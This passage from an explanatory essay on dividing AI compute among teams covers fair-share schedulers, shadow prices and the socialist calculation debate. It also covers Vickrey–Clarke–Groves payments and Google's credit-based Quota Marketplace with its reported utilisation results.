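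The first concerns fairness over the whole period. Suppose ten equally important teams share ten chips for ten rounds. One team needs all ten chips in the first round and none afterwards, while the others want all ten in every round. The fairest outcome is to give that team all ten chips in the first round and divide the other nine rounds equally among the rest, so that everyone gets ten chip-rounds. But in the first round, the scheduler cannot distinguish that team from the others, so it gives each team one chip. Priority in later rounds doesn't help the team because it no longer needs chips, so it ends up with one-tenth of its fair share. With *n* teams, *n* chips and *n* rounds, it gets 1/*n* of its fair share.

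In the market that Sivan and colleagues propose instead, the team would spend its whole budget in the first round. Their proof assumes that teams can estimate future prices and their own future demand, so a researcher who doesn't know what the next experiment will require can't make much use of this advantage.

Their second theorem concerns efficiency when chips are worth more to a team in some rounds than in others. Suppose two teams share two chips for two rounds, and both ask for two chips each time. The first team values a chip at 1 in the first round and at a small amount, ε, in the second. The other team's values are reversed. Since their requests are identical, each team gets one chip per round, for a total value of 1 + ε per team. If each team had both chips in the round when it valued them more, each would get a total value of 2.

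Under Karma, teams in this example could fix this by asking for chips only when they need them most. If the second team asked for nothing in the first round, it would have priority in the next and get both chips, and both teams would reach 2.

The same tactic wastes chips in another case. Suppose each round has two chips. Only the first team can use chips in the first round, where it values them at 0.4 each, and both teams value second-round chips at 1 each. If the first team takes the early chips, it gains 0.8, but the other team then gets both later chips. If it asks for nothing at first, it gets one later chip, worth 1, so it does better by leaving idle two chips that nobody else could use. Using those two chips as well would have given it 1.8 and still left the other team with one later chip.

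If teams that used more in the past went first instead, the second team would request chips early on that it had no use for, to get priority later. If past use did not count at all, neither team would have a reason to misreport, but the split of 1 + ε each would remain. Every chip-hour rule therefore fails in at least one of these cases.

### Where fair-share rules still work, and recent answers

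The proofs do not show how often such cases arise or how much value companies lose in practice. In a university cluster where most jobs are student experiments of similar importance, the losses may be small. Fair-share rules are also easy to run because nobody has to set budgets, and under max-min fairness a team only has to say how many chips it wants. The rules also protect small teams. In the cluster of 100 chips, the team that wants 20 gets all 20 no matter how many the other two request.

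Researchers have also looked for rules that work when values are unequal. Much of this work uses a simplified model in which one item is available in each round and its value to each user varies at random. *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) measures results against a user's "ideal utility", the most value the user could expect if limited to its fair share of the rounds. If a team is entitled to a quarter of 100 rounds and has urgent work in 25 of them, its ideal is to win those 25.

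According to *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), a user can secure half of this ideal even if all the others conspire against it. This holds both when users bid artificial credits for each item and under dynamic max-min fairness, which is Karma without the guaranteed share. Under dynamic max-min fairness, users can only say whether they want the item, so they have to show how much they value it by choosing when to ask. With randomised bids in credits, the paper reports a higher guarantee of about 59% for a user that has valuable work in one round out of *n*, where *n* is the number of users. These are worst-case guarantees, so users will often do better. But they do not overturn the second theorem, since half of the ideal can still be well short of Pareto efficiency.

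Credits can also show urgency directly if users choose how many to spend. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) illustrates this with two cars that meet at a junction, each with nine credits. The driver in a hurry bids six and the other bids two, so the driver in a hurry goes first. Teams that bid for chips this way would have to judge how many credits to save for later.

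## Shadow prices as a substitute for market prices

A planner who knows what chips are worth to each team can calculate the best division of a cluster. The calculation also yields a shadow price, which is the gain in the planner's objective from one more unit of a limited resource. A shadow price works much like a market price, although nobody buys or sells anything.

### Deriving the price

Suppose a company has *S* chips, and team *i* produces a value of *v*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) when it has *x*<sub>i</sub> of them. The planner wants to

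maximise Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) subject to Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *S*.

The standard method replaces the limit with a charge of λ per chip. The planner then maximises

Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − λ(Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> − *S*).

For any λ, the problem splits into a separate one for each team. A team should get chips until one more would add λ, so that *v*<sub>i</sub>′(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = λ, where *v*<sub>i</sub>′ is its marginal value. A team whose first chip would add less than λ gets none. The planner then looks for the λ at which the shares add up to *S*. The method works reliably only if each team's marginal value falls as it gets more chips.

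At that λ, a chip has the same marginal value for every team that gets chips, so moving one between those teams cannot raise the total value.

In a made-up example, three teams share a cluster of 100 chips. In thousands of dollars a week, *x* chips are worth 50 ln *x* to the product team, 30 ln *x* to the capability researchers and 20 ln *x* to the safety researchers. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of a team's chips adds the same value, and each extra chip adds less than the last. One more chip adds about 50/*x* for the product team, 30/*x* for capability research and 20/*x* for safety research. Total value is highest when these three amounts all equal the shadow price of a chip, λ. The teams' shares are then 50/λ, 30/λ and 20/λ, which add up to 100/λ. Since there are 100 chips, λ is 1 and the teams get 50, 30 and 20 chips.

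With an equal split of about 33 chips each, the marginal values would be 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Moving one chip from safety research to the product team would gain about $900 a week, and moving to the best split would gain about $6,900.

A λ of 1 means that the 101st chip would add about $1,000 a week. Renting it makes sense if it costs less than that. If chips cost more, the company should give some up. The figure holds only for small changes, because λ falls as the cluster grows. Doubling the cluster to 200 chips would add about $69,000 a week, not the $100,000 implied by $1,000 per chip, and would lower λ to 0.5.

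The shadow price of a chip, λ, is zero when some chips are idle. Suppose the product team could use at most 40 chips, capability research 25 and safety research 15. Twenty of the company's 100 chips would then be idle, and so would any chip it added. The company may still be paying a high rent for the idle chips, but lending them to someone would displace no other work.

The planner's own priorities determine λ. If managers doubled the weight on safety research from 20 to 40, the shares would become about 42, 25 and 33, and λ would rise to 1.2. If their weights leave out what a safety finding is worth to other developers, λ will not include that value.

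### Finding the price by trial and error

A planner can find λ without knowing any team's values. It announces a price per chip, and each team replies with the number it would want at that price. If the teams want more chips than there are, the planner raises the price, and if chips are left over, it lowers it. In the three-team example, the replies would be:

| Announced price | Product | Capability research | Safety research | Total demand |
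|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 125 |
| 1.25 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The planner has to choose the size of each price adjustment carefully. If the price starts at 1.10 and the planner changes it by 0.01 for every chip of excess demand or supply, the next price is about 1.01. With a change of 0.03 per chip, the price falls to 0.83, then rises to 1.45, and the swings keep growing.

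The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed this kind of trial and error for a whole socialist economy in 1936. His model kept a free market for consumer goods, according to the Mises Institute's edition of *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the essay Lange was answering. A Central Planning Board set the prices of all inputs, and the managers of state enterprises had to minimise costs and produce until marginal cost equalled price. The board would use shortages and surpluses to decide which prices to correct.

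The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich reached similar prices by a different route, while looking for the best production plan under limits on resources. He first used them as an aid to calculation. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) recalled that he had called them "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations", because they follow from the planning problem itself. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the prize, named them "shadow prices". In his own lecture, Koopmans explained that an optimal plan has one such price for each resource, intermediate good and end product.

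Kantorovich wanted planners to use these valuations to guide local managers, so that whatever was profitable for an enterprise would also benefit the whole economy. Prices alone cannot always do this. Suppose team A has work for 80 chips worth 3 per chip, and team B has work for 80 chips worth 2 per chip. If there are 100 chips, A should get 80 and B 20, and the shadow price λ is 2. But B wants all 80 at any price below 2 and none at any price above it. At 2, B does equally well with any number of chips, so no price gives it a reason to choose 20 in particular.

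Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, solved this by having the centre remember earlier replies and combine them. Their method alternates between a central problem and a separate problem for each part of the organisation. In the example, it would go like this:

1. The centre announces a price of zero. A proposes to use 80 chips for a value of 240, and B proposes to use 80 chips for a value of 160.
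2. The centre finds the best mixture of these plans that fits into 100 chips, which is all of A's plan and a quarter of B's, for a total value of 280.
3. Another chip would allow the centre to carry out a further eightieth of B's plan, worth 2, so it announces a price of 2.
4. At that price, neither team can propose anything that would improve the mixture, and the procedure stops.

Kantorovich called this work brilliant, but it does not make the teams fully independent, because the centre has to tell B to carry out a quarter of its plan. The 1964 article *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* showed that in many cases no set of prices will lead divisions acting independently to make the best decisions for the company.

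The exchange can also run in the opposite direction, with the centre assigning quantities and each enterprise reporting what another unit would be worth to it. János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták published this method in 1965. If the three AI teams started with equal shares, they would report 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the centre would move chips to the product team until all three reported the same value.

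### The objections of Mises and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. Planners have to compare methods of production, such as one that uses a lot of steel and little labour with one that does the opposite. The comparison requires a common unit, because nobody can subtract hours of work from tonnes of steel. Mises held that only market exchange between private owners can supply this unit for machines and materials. A state that owns all the factories would therefore have no meaningful prices for their inputs and no way to find the cheapest method.

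Kantorovich's valuations contradict the premise that only exchange can supply the unit. In the three-team example, λ can be calculated from the teams' values and the number of chips, without any sale. The planner must still put revenue and safety findings into a common unit first.

Defenders of Mises see planners' use of prices as a concession to him. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) argues that socialists who adopted proposals like Lange's had implicitly accepted Mises's argument. This is only partly right, because those socialists accepted that planners need some kind of price but denied that prices require private owners. An AI company is in an easier position than the state Mises had in mind, because it can compare its shadow price, λ, with the rent that other companies actually pay for chips.

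Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection concerns the information used in the calculation. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs it as the claim that the relevant knowledge is dispersed among many people, is tied to particular situations and often changes too fast for anyone to centralise. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions, and that they can learn what they need to know about everyone else's circumstances from market prices.

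Lange's method partly answers the point about dispersed knowledge, since the product team only has to report how many chips it wants at a price of 1.25, not why. But the team still has to know that number. Some knowledge is tacit, which means that people use it without being able to state it, and an engineer may discover how useful a bigger experiment is only by running it. Buyers in a real market face the same uncertainty, but they lose money when they are wrong, while a manager answering a planner's hypothetical question may not.

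Hayek also objected that Lange's system would be too slow. He expected a board to fix prices for long periods and broad categories of goods, while traders could respond immediately to differences in quality, time and place. This objection is much weaker for a modern cluster, where software can recalculate a separate price for each type of chip in each quarter of an hour.

Shadow prices do not solve the problem of discovery, because the functions *v*<sub>i</sub> cover only projects that somebody has already thought of. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) distinguishes dividing resources among known goods from searching for new products and methods. If OpenAI had based its shadow price on most of its researchers' estimates, its early, unpopular work on reasoning models would probably have received few chips.

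Kantorovich conceded in his Nobel lecture that planners' data often contained considerable errors or did not exist, because nobody had needed them before. Soviet managers were also judged by actual prices and official targets, which did not match his valuations. He said nobody had yet found an effective and generally acceptable way to apply the methods to planning a whole national economy.

### Whether machine learning removes the knowledge problem

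Some supporters of planning believe that better computers and forecasts have overcome these objections. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) divides the arguments against planning into moral, computational and epistemic ones. It claims that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. Against the epistemic argument, it argues that consumption often changes slowly, so standard machine learning models, combined with people's own predictions, can forecast demand.

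This is plausible for some uses of compute. Customers' requests to an AI model follow the working day, and a provider can predict the next evening's peak from its detailed records. But records of past research are a much weaker guide to a new kind of experiment. A model trained on teams' past requests would also reproduce any exaggeration in them, unless someone could observe what the chips were really worth.

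Simulations have not settled whether shadow prices can substitute for market prices. Fernández Salguero compared a computational planner with two kinds of simulated market in artificial economies with 150 sectors, using a "loss" that combined unmet demand, inequality, pollution and other failures. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a version with more arbitrage and hedging.

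Fernández Salguero stresses that the comparison favoured the planner from the start. The planner could see which sectors supplied which others, while the market's firms did not use that information. In a representative economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm assigned. The simulation also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. The result is therefore little evidence on whether planning with machine learning would beat a real market, and Fernández Salguero does not claim otherwise.

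### Prices that software has computed for AI

In 2026 several researchers computed shadow prices for inference, where software can estimate the value of each request, so no employee has to report it. One use is dividing a limited number of tokens, the word fragments a language model generates, among questions of different difficulty. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a mathematics model gained almost no accuracy from a short attempt at a hard problem, but that accuracy rose sharply once the attempt was long enough and eventually levelled off.

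The method uses a small language model to predict how many tokens each question needs. It then searches for a price at which the questions' total demand matches the budget, repeatedly testing the midpoint of a price range and keeping the half that must contain the right price. A question gets no tokens if its expected benefit is lower than the price of the tokens it needs.

Wan and colleagues tested this on batches of 500 mathematics questions. In a batch of mixed difficulty with an average of 256 tokens per question, accuracy was 14.6%, compared with 3.0% when every question got 256 tokens. With an average of 2,048 tokens, the gap was much smaller, at 22.8% against 21.6%. The prediction was useful but imperfect, since a planner who knew the true length of every solution would have reached 19.0% with the smaller budget.

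The gain came from abandoning the hardest questions, and customers who asked those questions would object. A different way of estimating values can take compute from other questions instead. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), every question gets the maximum budget when the price is zero. As the price rises, the easiest questions lose compute first, because extra compute improves their answers least.

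Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, calculated the shadow price of chips in a simulated fleet of 512 accelerators running three models. Customers who want an immediate answer pay a fixed price. The remaining capacity goes to "spot" work, which the provider can interrupt but must finish by a deadline. On a typical Monday, the shadow price was zero for 20 hours because chips were idle. It was positive in the four evening hours when the fleet was full, peaking at $1.51 per accelerator-hour.

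Because the models share the fleet, a shortage in one affects them all. When Zhu raised immediate demand for the largest model by half at the peak hour, the best spot prices for the other two models rose by 31%. The calculation also has to account for the fact that chips generate more tokens per second in total when they process many requests together, but each customer waits longer. One immediate token therefore displaces 1.24 to 1.51 spot tokens, depending on the model.

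The price a customer pays is not the shadow price. Zhu's provider maximises its own profit and has no competitor for its spare capacity, so its best spot price is

*p* = (π + *c*) / 2,

where π is the price of an immediate token and *c* is the full cost of a spot token, including the shadow price of the chips. When chips are idle, *c* is close to zero and the best spot price is about half the immediate price. This matches the 50% discount that the major providers give on work that can wait, but only because Zhu assumes that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between zero and the immediate price. On the simulated Monday, charging half price all day lost 1.8% of the best possible profit from spot work, all of it in the four busy hours.

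Prices can also depend on how long a job can wait. On a day of high demand for one model, the peak spot price for work due within 15 minutes was 78% of the price for immediate work, and for work due within four hours it was 53%. A planner can use these prices to distinguish an urgent job from one that could run at any time, which is not possible from a request for 1,000 chips for the whole quarter.

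In a simulated week with a sudden surge and a power cutback, Zhu's software raised profit by 7.4% compared with a fixed half price. It captured 93% of the gain possible with perfect forecasts, and each calculation took about 7 milliseconds. Part of the gain came from moving chips and power between models rather than from the prices.

Other data-centre resources also have shadow prices. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) describes software that keeps separate prices for memory and places in a processing batch on each device. The software compares the reward from each request with the cost of the resources the request would use, and adjusts the prices as it runs because solving the whole problem again would take too long. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) calculates how much revenue a provider gives up to meet a stricter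 service target. In replays of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on ten GPUs, treating customers more equally while the model generated their answers cost almost no revenue, but faster answers required giving up a lot of revenue as the target approached 0.022 seconds per token.

A shadow price can mislead if the planner measures the load wrongly. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives the example of an overloaded provider that sends customers to a smaller model, which answers in 60 milliseconds instead of 100. If 60% of the answers are unsatisfactory and 80% of those customers ask again, each task takes an average of 1.92 attempts and 115 milliseconds. The smaller model saves electricity but uses 15% more capacity, so the switch makes the overload worse.

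Sanabria also tested a rule that recalculates the shadow price every hour and sends each class of customers to the model that is cheapest at that price. In simulations based loosely on five AI companies, the rule did about as well as a whole-day plan, or slightly better, in three cases. In the other two, modelled on Anthropic and Google, its total cost, including a penalty for long queues, was 124 and 788 times that of the plan. The rule did not account for the next surge, and it had to send each class to a single model even when splitting the class was the best solution. The ratios depend on the size of the queue penalty Sanabria chose, so they are not estimates of either company's losses.

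None of these works puts a price on the choice between serving customers and doing research. Anthropic does not appear to use such prices even for its customer-facing choices. Sanabria quotes a job advertisement that describes the company's compute allocation as "only loosely tied to the user outcomes we ultimately care about".

### Training runs that cannot be divided

The price method assumes that a team can use a few more or a few fewer chips. Suppose instead that two training runs each need 60 of a company's 100 chips, and that one is worth 90 and the other 80. The first team will pay up to 1.50 per chip and the second up to 1.33. Below 1.33, both teams ask for chips and total demand is 120. Just above it, only the first team asks, for 60, and 40 chips go unused. No price clears the market, because none brings demand to 100.

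At a price of 1.40, the company still chooses the more valuable run, which is the best it can do with these two projects. But the price is a poor guide to other decisions. The manager might conclude that another chip is worth 1.40, when one more chip would be useless and 20 more would make room for the second run and add 80. Small experiments worth 0.50 per chip could fill the 40 idle chips and add 20, but their owners will not ask for chips at 1.40. If the planner lowers the price to 0.50 to attract them, the owners of both large runs will ask for chips again.

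Prices can also lead a company to choose the wrong project. Suppose a company has 100 chips and two possible training runs, one that needs 60 chips and is worth 90, and another that needs all 100 and is worth 120. The company should choose the larger run, but the smaller one is worth more per chip. A price below 1.2 per chip would therefore attract both runs, and a price between 1.2 and 1.5 would attract only the smaller one.

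The problem is smaller when each job is a small part of the total. The questions that Wan and colleagues studied are also partly indivisible, since a question that gets too few tokens produces nothing. A slight rise in price can therefore cut a question's demand from hundreds of tokens to zero. But a batch of 500 questions had at least 128,000 tokens to share, so dropping one question hardly changes total demand, whereas dropping a run that needs 60% of the cluster changes it greatly.

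For large runs, the planner can instead list the combinations of projects that fit on the cluster and choose the combination with the highest total value. Teams must then report what each whole project is worth, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

### Paying for the harm to others

Three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, developed a payment rule in the 1960s and 1970s that removes this reason. Each team reports its values, and the planner chooses the allocation with the highest total. A team then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that all the others obtain:

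payment = (the others' best total without the team) − (the others' total in the chosen allocation).

With the runs worth 90 and 80, the first team wins and pays 80, the value of the run it displaces. The loser pays nothing. The winner would still pay 80 if it claimed a value of 200. If it claimed less than 80, it would lose a run that leaves it 10 better off. The loser could win by claiming more than 90, but it would then pay 90 for a run worth 80. Each team therefore does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report.

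The rule also works when chips are divisible. In the three-team example, the payments are lower than they would be at a price of 1 per chip:

| Team | Chips | Cost at a price of 1 | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 50 | 50 | 34.7 |
| Capability research | 30 | 30 | 25.0 |
| Safety research | 20 | 20 | 17.9 |

Without the product team, the two research teams would have 60 and 40 chips, and another chip would be worth only 0.5 to them. The product team's first chip therefore displaces work worth 0.5, and its fiftieth displaces work worth 1. At a uniform price, a large team can gain by asking for slightly fewer chips than it wants, because this lowers the price of all its chips. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule prevents this by charging each team the value of the work it displaces. The Themis scheduler's auction follows a similar logic but withholds GPUs from the winners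 instead of charging them money.

This protection takes a lot of information and computation. Teams have to tell the planner how much they value every allocation they might receive, which Lange's method let them keep private. The planner must solve the allocation problem once with everyone included, then again for each team that receives chips, leaving that team out. With 50 indivisible jobs, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations, although good software does not have to check them all.

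The company must also decide what to do with the payments. If it keeps them, honest teams have less to spend on other things. Refunding them can give teams a new reason to misreport, and in general no rule can refund all the money without creating that incentive.

Teams can still cheat by acting together. Suppose one run needs all 100 chips and is worth 100, while two smaller projects need 50 chips each and are worth 40 each. If everyone is honest, the large run wins and pays 80. But if both small teams claim a value of 100, they win and pay nothing, because the total claimed value for everyone else is 100 with or without each team. The company ends up with projects worth 80 instead of 100.

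Finally, the rule assumes that teams care about what they pay. A start-up that rents chips with its investors' money does, but a team inside a large company may not if it loses any unspent budget at the end of the quarter.

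## Internal markets run on credits

In an internal market, each team gets a budget of credits that it can save from one week to the next. A team that spends credits on a routine job has fewer left for an urgent one, so it has a reason to care about prices even though it pays no real money.

### Earlier markets for computer time

In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described an auction of computer time in *A Futures Market in Computer Time*. The price rose and fell with demand, and administrators could still give the more important projects better access. The auction also avoided the regular swings in use that often came with monthly schemes.

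Google later tried auctions on a larger scale, for ordinary computing. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions of quotas for processors, memory and disk space. Engineering teams received budget dollars and could trade quotas with each other or with the company. A team could list several equally suitable bundles, such as the same resources in either of two clusters, and name the most it would pay.

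The method was a clock auction. Software started each resource at a reserve price and added up what teams would buy and sell. It then raised the price of every resource that was short and repeated the calculation until nothing was short. All buyers of a resource paid the same unit price. Google set high reserve prices in crowded clusters and low ones in underused clusters.

Teams mostly bid for resources in underused clusters and offered to sell resources in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, because moving would have meant reworking their software. Without a market, the company would have had to decide who should move while knowing little about how much work moving would be for each team.

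Teams also learned to bid close to the final price. Over three successive auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. But some teams learned to profit from price differences between one auction and the next, so Google designed a new budgeting process that discouraged hoarding.

The auctions showed that teams respond to prices, but they are weaker evidence that bidding found the right prices, because Google's reserve prices already steered teams towards the emptier clusters. Stokely and colleagues also had no comparison group of teams that stayed under the old system.

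Earlier computing markets had failed to catch on, and *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) gave several reasons. Users had to predict how much computing a job would need and put a value on it, but few people know what four hours of processor time are worth a week before a conference deadline. Heavy users ran out of the artificial money, others hoarded it, and each new user's starting balance added to inflation. A market also forced a community to say openly whose work it wanted to favour.

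Shneidman and colleagues thought the bidding interface would matter most in whether users accepted a market, yet researchers had hardly studied it. They also suggested using real money. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions for shared research networks, where some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of bidding. Its remedies were a "buy-it-now" option at a higher price and a tax on saved credits.

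### How Google's Quota Marketplace works

Amin Vahdat, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, also helped build Google's Quota Marketplace, which Sivan and colleagues described in July 2026. The market allocates several hundred thousand accelerators, a double-digit percentage of Google's machine-learning fleet, and has several thousand users a day. It handles training jobs, which tolerate interruptions better than models answering customers' requests.

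For this part of the fleet, managers now decide how much purchasing power each group should have instead of negotiating over chips every quarter. Company administrators give each business unit a market weight, which is its total purchasing power. Administrators in each unit then give its teams an income in credits.

Each unit issues its own credits, much as a country issues its own currency. If a unit has a market weight of 1,000 and issues 500 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 standard units in the company-wide market. If it issues 1,000 credits an hour instead, each is worth 1. The unit as a whole can buy no more than before, but a team whose credit income has not changed can buy only half as much.

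Google charges the business units real money for their market weights, so a unit that wants more purchasing power has less to spend on staff or equipment. This partly addresses the worry about artificial money, but individual teams can still spend their credits only on chips.

The market then runs in a continuous cycle:

1. An engineer submits a job in the usual way and places it in the team's priority queue.
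2. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and decides how much the team will offer for each type of chip.
3. About once a minute, the software calculates a price for each type of chip that balances demand with supply.
4. The market tells the scheduler how many chips each team has won, and the scheduler starts the jobs.
5. Every five minutes, the system pays teams their income and charges them for the chips their jobs actually occupied.

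Engineers can set a maximum price for a job, and a team cannot bid more than a chosen multiple of its income. Most users keep the default settings, so they don't have to work out what an hour of chip time is worth to them. A dashboard shows current prices, several months of past prices and the team's balance.

Another rule stops bids from fluctuating sharply by limiting each team to a bid it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes. A team with 240 credits and no income could therefore bid at most 2 credits a minute.

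### How the price divides the chips

If team *i* wants *d*<sub>i</sub> chips and bids *b*<sub>i</sub> credits, and the price per chip is *p*, it receives

*x*<sub>i</sub> = min(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>i</sub> / *p*).

The team gets every chip it wants if its bid covers the cost, and otherwise as many as the bid will buy. In a made-up example, three teams compete for the same type of chip:

| Team | Bid in credits | Chips wanted | Share of 100 chips | Share of 60 chips |
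|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 60 | 80 | 53.3 | 30 |
| Vision | 30 | 50 | 26.7 | 15 |
| Audio | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 |

Suppose there are 100 chips. If all three teams spent their whole bids, a total of 120 credits, each chip would cost 1.2 credits. At that price the audio team's 30 credits would buy 25 chips, but it wants only 20. The other two teams therefore spend their 90 credits on the remaining 80 chips, which gives a price of 1.125 credits per chip. The audio team pays 22.5 credits and keeps the other 7.5.

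If Google then takes back 40 chips to handle a surge in customer traffic, the price rises to 2 at the next calculation. Each team now spends its whole bid, and the shares fall to 30, 15 and 15 without a manager having to decide who loses chips. If there were more than 150 chips, every team would get all it wanted and the price would be zero.

In any single minute, this rule gives the same result as max-min fairness with the bids as weights, but each team chooses its own weight, within its budget. It can bid little for routine work and outbid the others when it has a deadline. Chip-hour rules such as Karma give a team no way to bid more for urgent work.

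An administrator can also get one team more chips without choosing which team to take them from. If the language team's bid doubles to 120 credits while 60 chips are available, the price rises from 2 to 3 credits per chip. The language team gets 40 chips, and the vision and audio teams get 10 each, a third fewer than before. Sivan and colleagues point out that credits, unlike chips, are not zero-sum. The teams that lose chips may find it harder to object to a price rise than to a manager who took the chips away.

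Some business units own chips that they bought before the market existed, and their teams have first call on them. The unit adds these chips to those it buys in the shared market and charges its teams just enough to cover the purchase. If it owns *s* chips and buys *z* more, the price inside the unit is

*p*<sub>unit</sub> = *p*<sub>shared</sub> × *z* / (*s* + *z*).

A unit that owns 30 chips and buys 30 more at 2 credits each has 60 chips for 60 credits, so it charges its teams 1 credit per chip. A unit that owns none has to buy every chip, so it charges its teams 2 credits.

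This takes account of what the unit paid for its chips, but it makes the price a less reliable guide to their best use. A team in the unit that owns the chips can run a job for which it would pay 1.5 credits per chip, while a team in another unit cannot run one for which it would pay 1.8. Google supports these owned chips for legacy reasons, and Sivan and colleagues intend the market to manage a supply that all units share.

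### What Google measured

Sivan and colleagues compared two similarly sized pools of one popular type of chip, one in the market and one static. Each had hundreds of thousands of chips.

| Average share of chips | Quota Marketplace | Static pool |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 93% | 75% |
| In use for low-priority work | 5.67% | 33.5% |

Low-priority, or "opportunistic", jobs run on whatever chips are free. Excluding these jobs, about 87% of the market's chips were doing work the company had prioritised, compared with about 42% in the static pool.

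The market also gave Google a use for the chips it held for traffic surges and those that arrived early. Google could put many of these into the market because it could take them back within minutes. Over ten weeks, they added at least about 25% to the market's capacity, which amounted to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Teams also found new chips quickly. When Google added new accelerators to both a market pool and a static pool, use in the market rose almost as fast as supply, while use in the static pool lagged well behind. Google did not broadly announce the chips in the market, but their low price attracted users.

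In another case, Google introduced a type of chip that could partly replace an older one. Teams had to adapt their software to use it, so demand was low at first and the price was very low. Engineers told each other about the cheap chips by chat and email, and the price rose almost to that of the older type.

All of these figures come from the people who built the market, and Google did not assign teams or jobs to the two pools at random. Some of the difference between 93% and 75% could therefore come from the kinds of work in each pool. A team that needs chips on call may prefer a static pool, where it can hold them idle, while a team with flexible experiments can run them almost whenever chips are free.

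The fall in low-priority work also partly follows from the design. The market allocates almost all chips by bids, so few are left for jobs without one. An experiment that would have run on a spare chip in the static pool may now run on one won with a low bid, and so count as prioritised. The change still matters because bids determine which waiting jobs run first.

The market differs from the static pool both in using prices and in reassigning chips across business units every minute, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A max-min scheduler that reassigned chips as often without prices might also have filled most of the idle chips and recovered some of the spare capacity. The new chip type is better evidence for the effect of prices, because teams changed their software to get cheaper chips.

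A busy chip may be doing useless work. The market gives teams less reason to run pointless jobs just to protect a quota, because they have to spend credits to use a chip. But Sivan and colleagues did not measure whether the extra computing led to better models or more revenue.

### Chips in the wrong place or the wrong shape

A team can win chips in the market and still be unable to start its job. Google first considered running a separate market in each location, but prices in such small markets would have been unstable, so it ran one market for each type of chip across all locations. In about 10% of cases, a job that had to run in a particular location faced a shortage there even though its team had won enough chips overall.

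Large jobs also need chips connected in the right way. A 64-chip job often needs a four-by-four-by-four block of 16 linked machines. The market allocates chips by number, not by layout, so 64 free chips may be scattered among other jobs. The scheduler then has to interrupt some of those jobs to clear a block. This happens in about 1% of cases.

Jobs in the market are interrupted somewhat more often than in static pools, because a team can lose chips whenever the price rises. The 120-minute rule only partly solves this problem. Delays between submitting a job and starting it wasted another 1.3% of capacity across the fleet. Google has since cut the delay to about 30 seconds by moving the choice of location into the market software.

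This change removed some conflicts between the market and the scheduler, but it also made a failure of the central software more serious. In the original design, the scheduler could keep using the last valid quotas if the market stopped working. Jobs would still run, but more of them would use leftover chips instead of chips they had won.

### What the efficiency theorem assumes

Sivan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a market like theirs is Pareto efficient even when a team values chips more at some times than at others. No chip-hour rule can guarantee this.

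Their model has one type of chip and a fixed supply, with no chips that belong to particular units. Each team receives its whole budget at the start and spends it over a number of rounds. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that another allocation would make one team better off and no team worse off.
2. At the market's prices, that team's new set of chips must cost more than its old one. Otherwise it would have bought the new set.
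3. Every other team's new set must cost at least as much as its old one. Otherwise the team could have bought the new set and spent the rest of its budget on more chips.
4. The new allocation as a whole would therefore cost more than the old one.
5. But both allocations contain the same chips at the same prices, so their total costs must be equal. The better allocation cannot exist.

In the earlier example, two teams share two chips and have urgent work in different rounds. Each team would spend its whole budget in its urgent round and get both chips.

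This requires each team to know its future demand and future prices. A team that expected low demand across the market next week might save its credits until then, and find that every other team had done the same. The proof also assumes that every team could always use more chips than it gets, which is realistic while chips are scarce but not on a weekend when demand is low.

The theorem also assumes that no team is large enough to affect the price, which is doubtful for a team with a very large training run. Suppose 60 chips are available, the language team bids 60 credits, and the other teams bid 60 in total. The price is 2 credits per chip, and the language team gets 30 chips. If it bids 90 instead, the price rises to 2.5 and it gets 36. The 6 extra chips cost it 30 credits, or 5 each, so it may prefer to bid less than it would at a fixed price.

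*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang) studied this problem in a similar market. Users split fixed budgets into bids on several machines, knowing how each bid would affect the price. Each user received a share of a machine equal to their share of the total bids on it.

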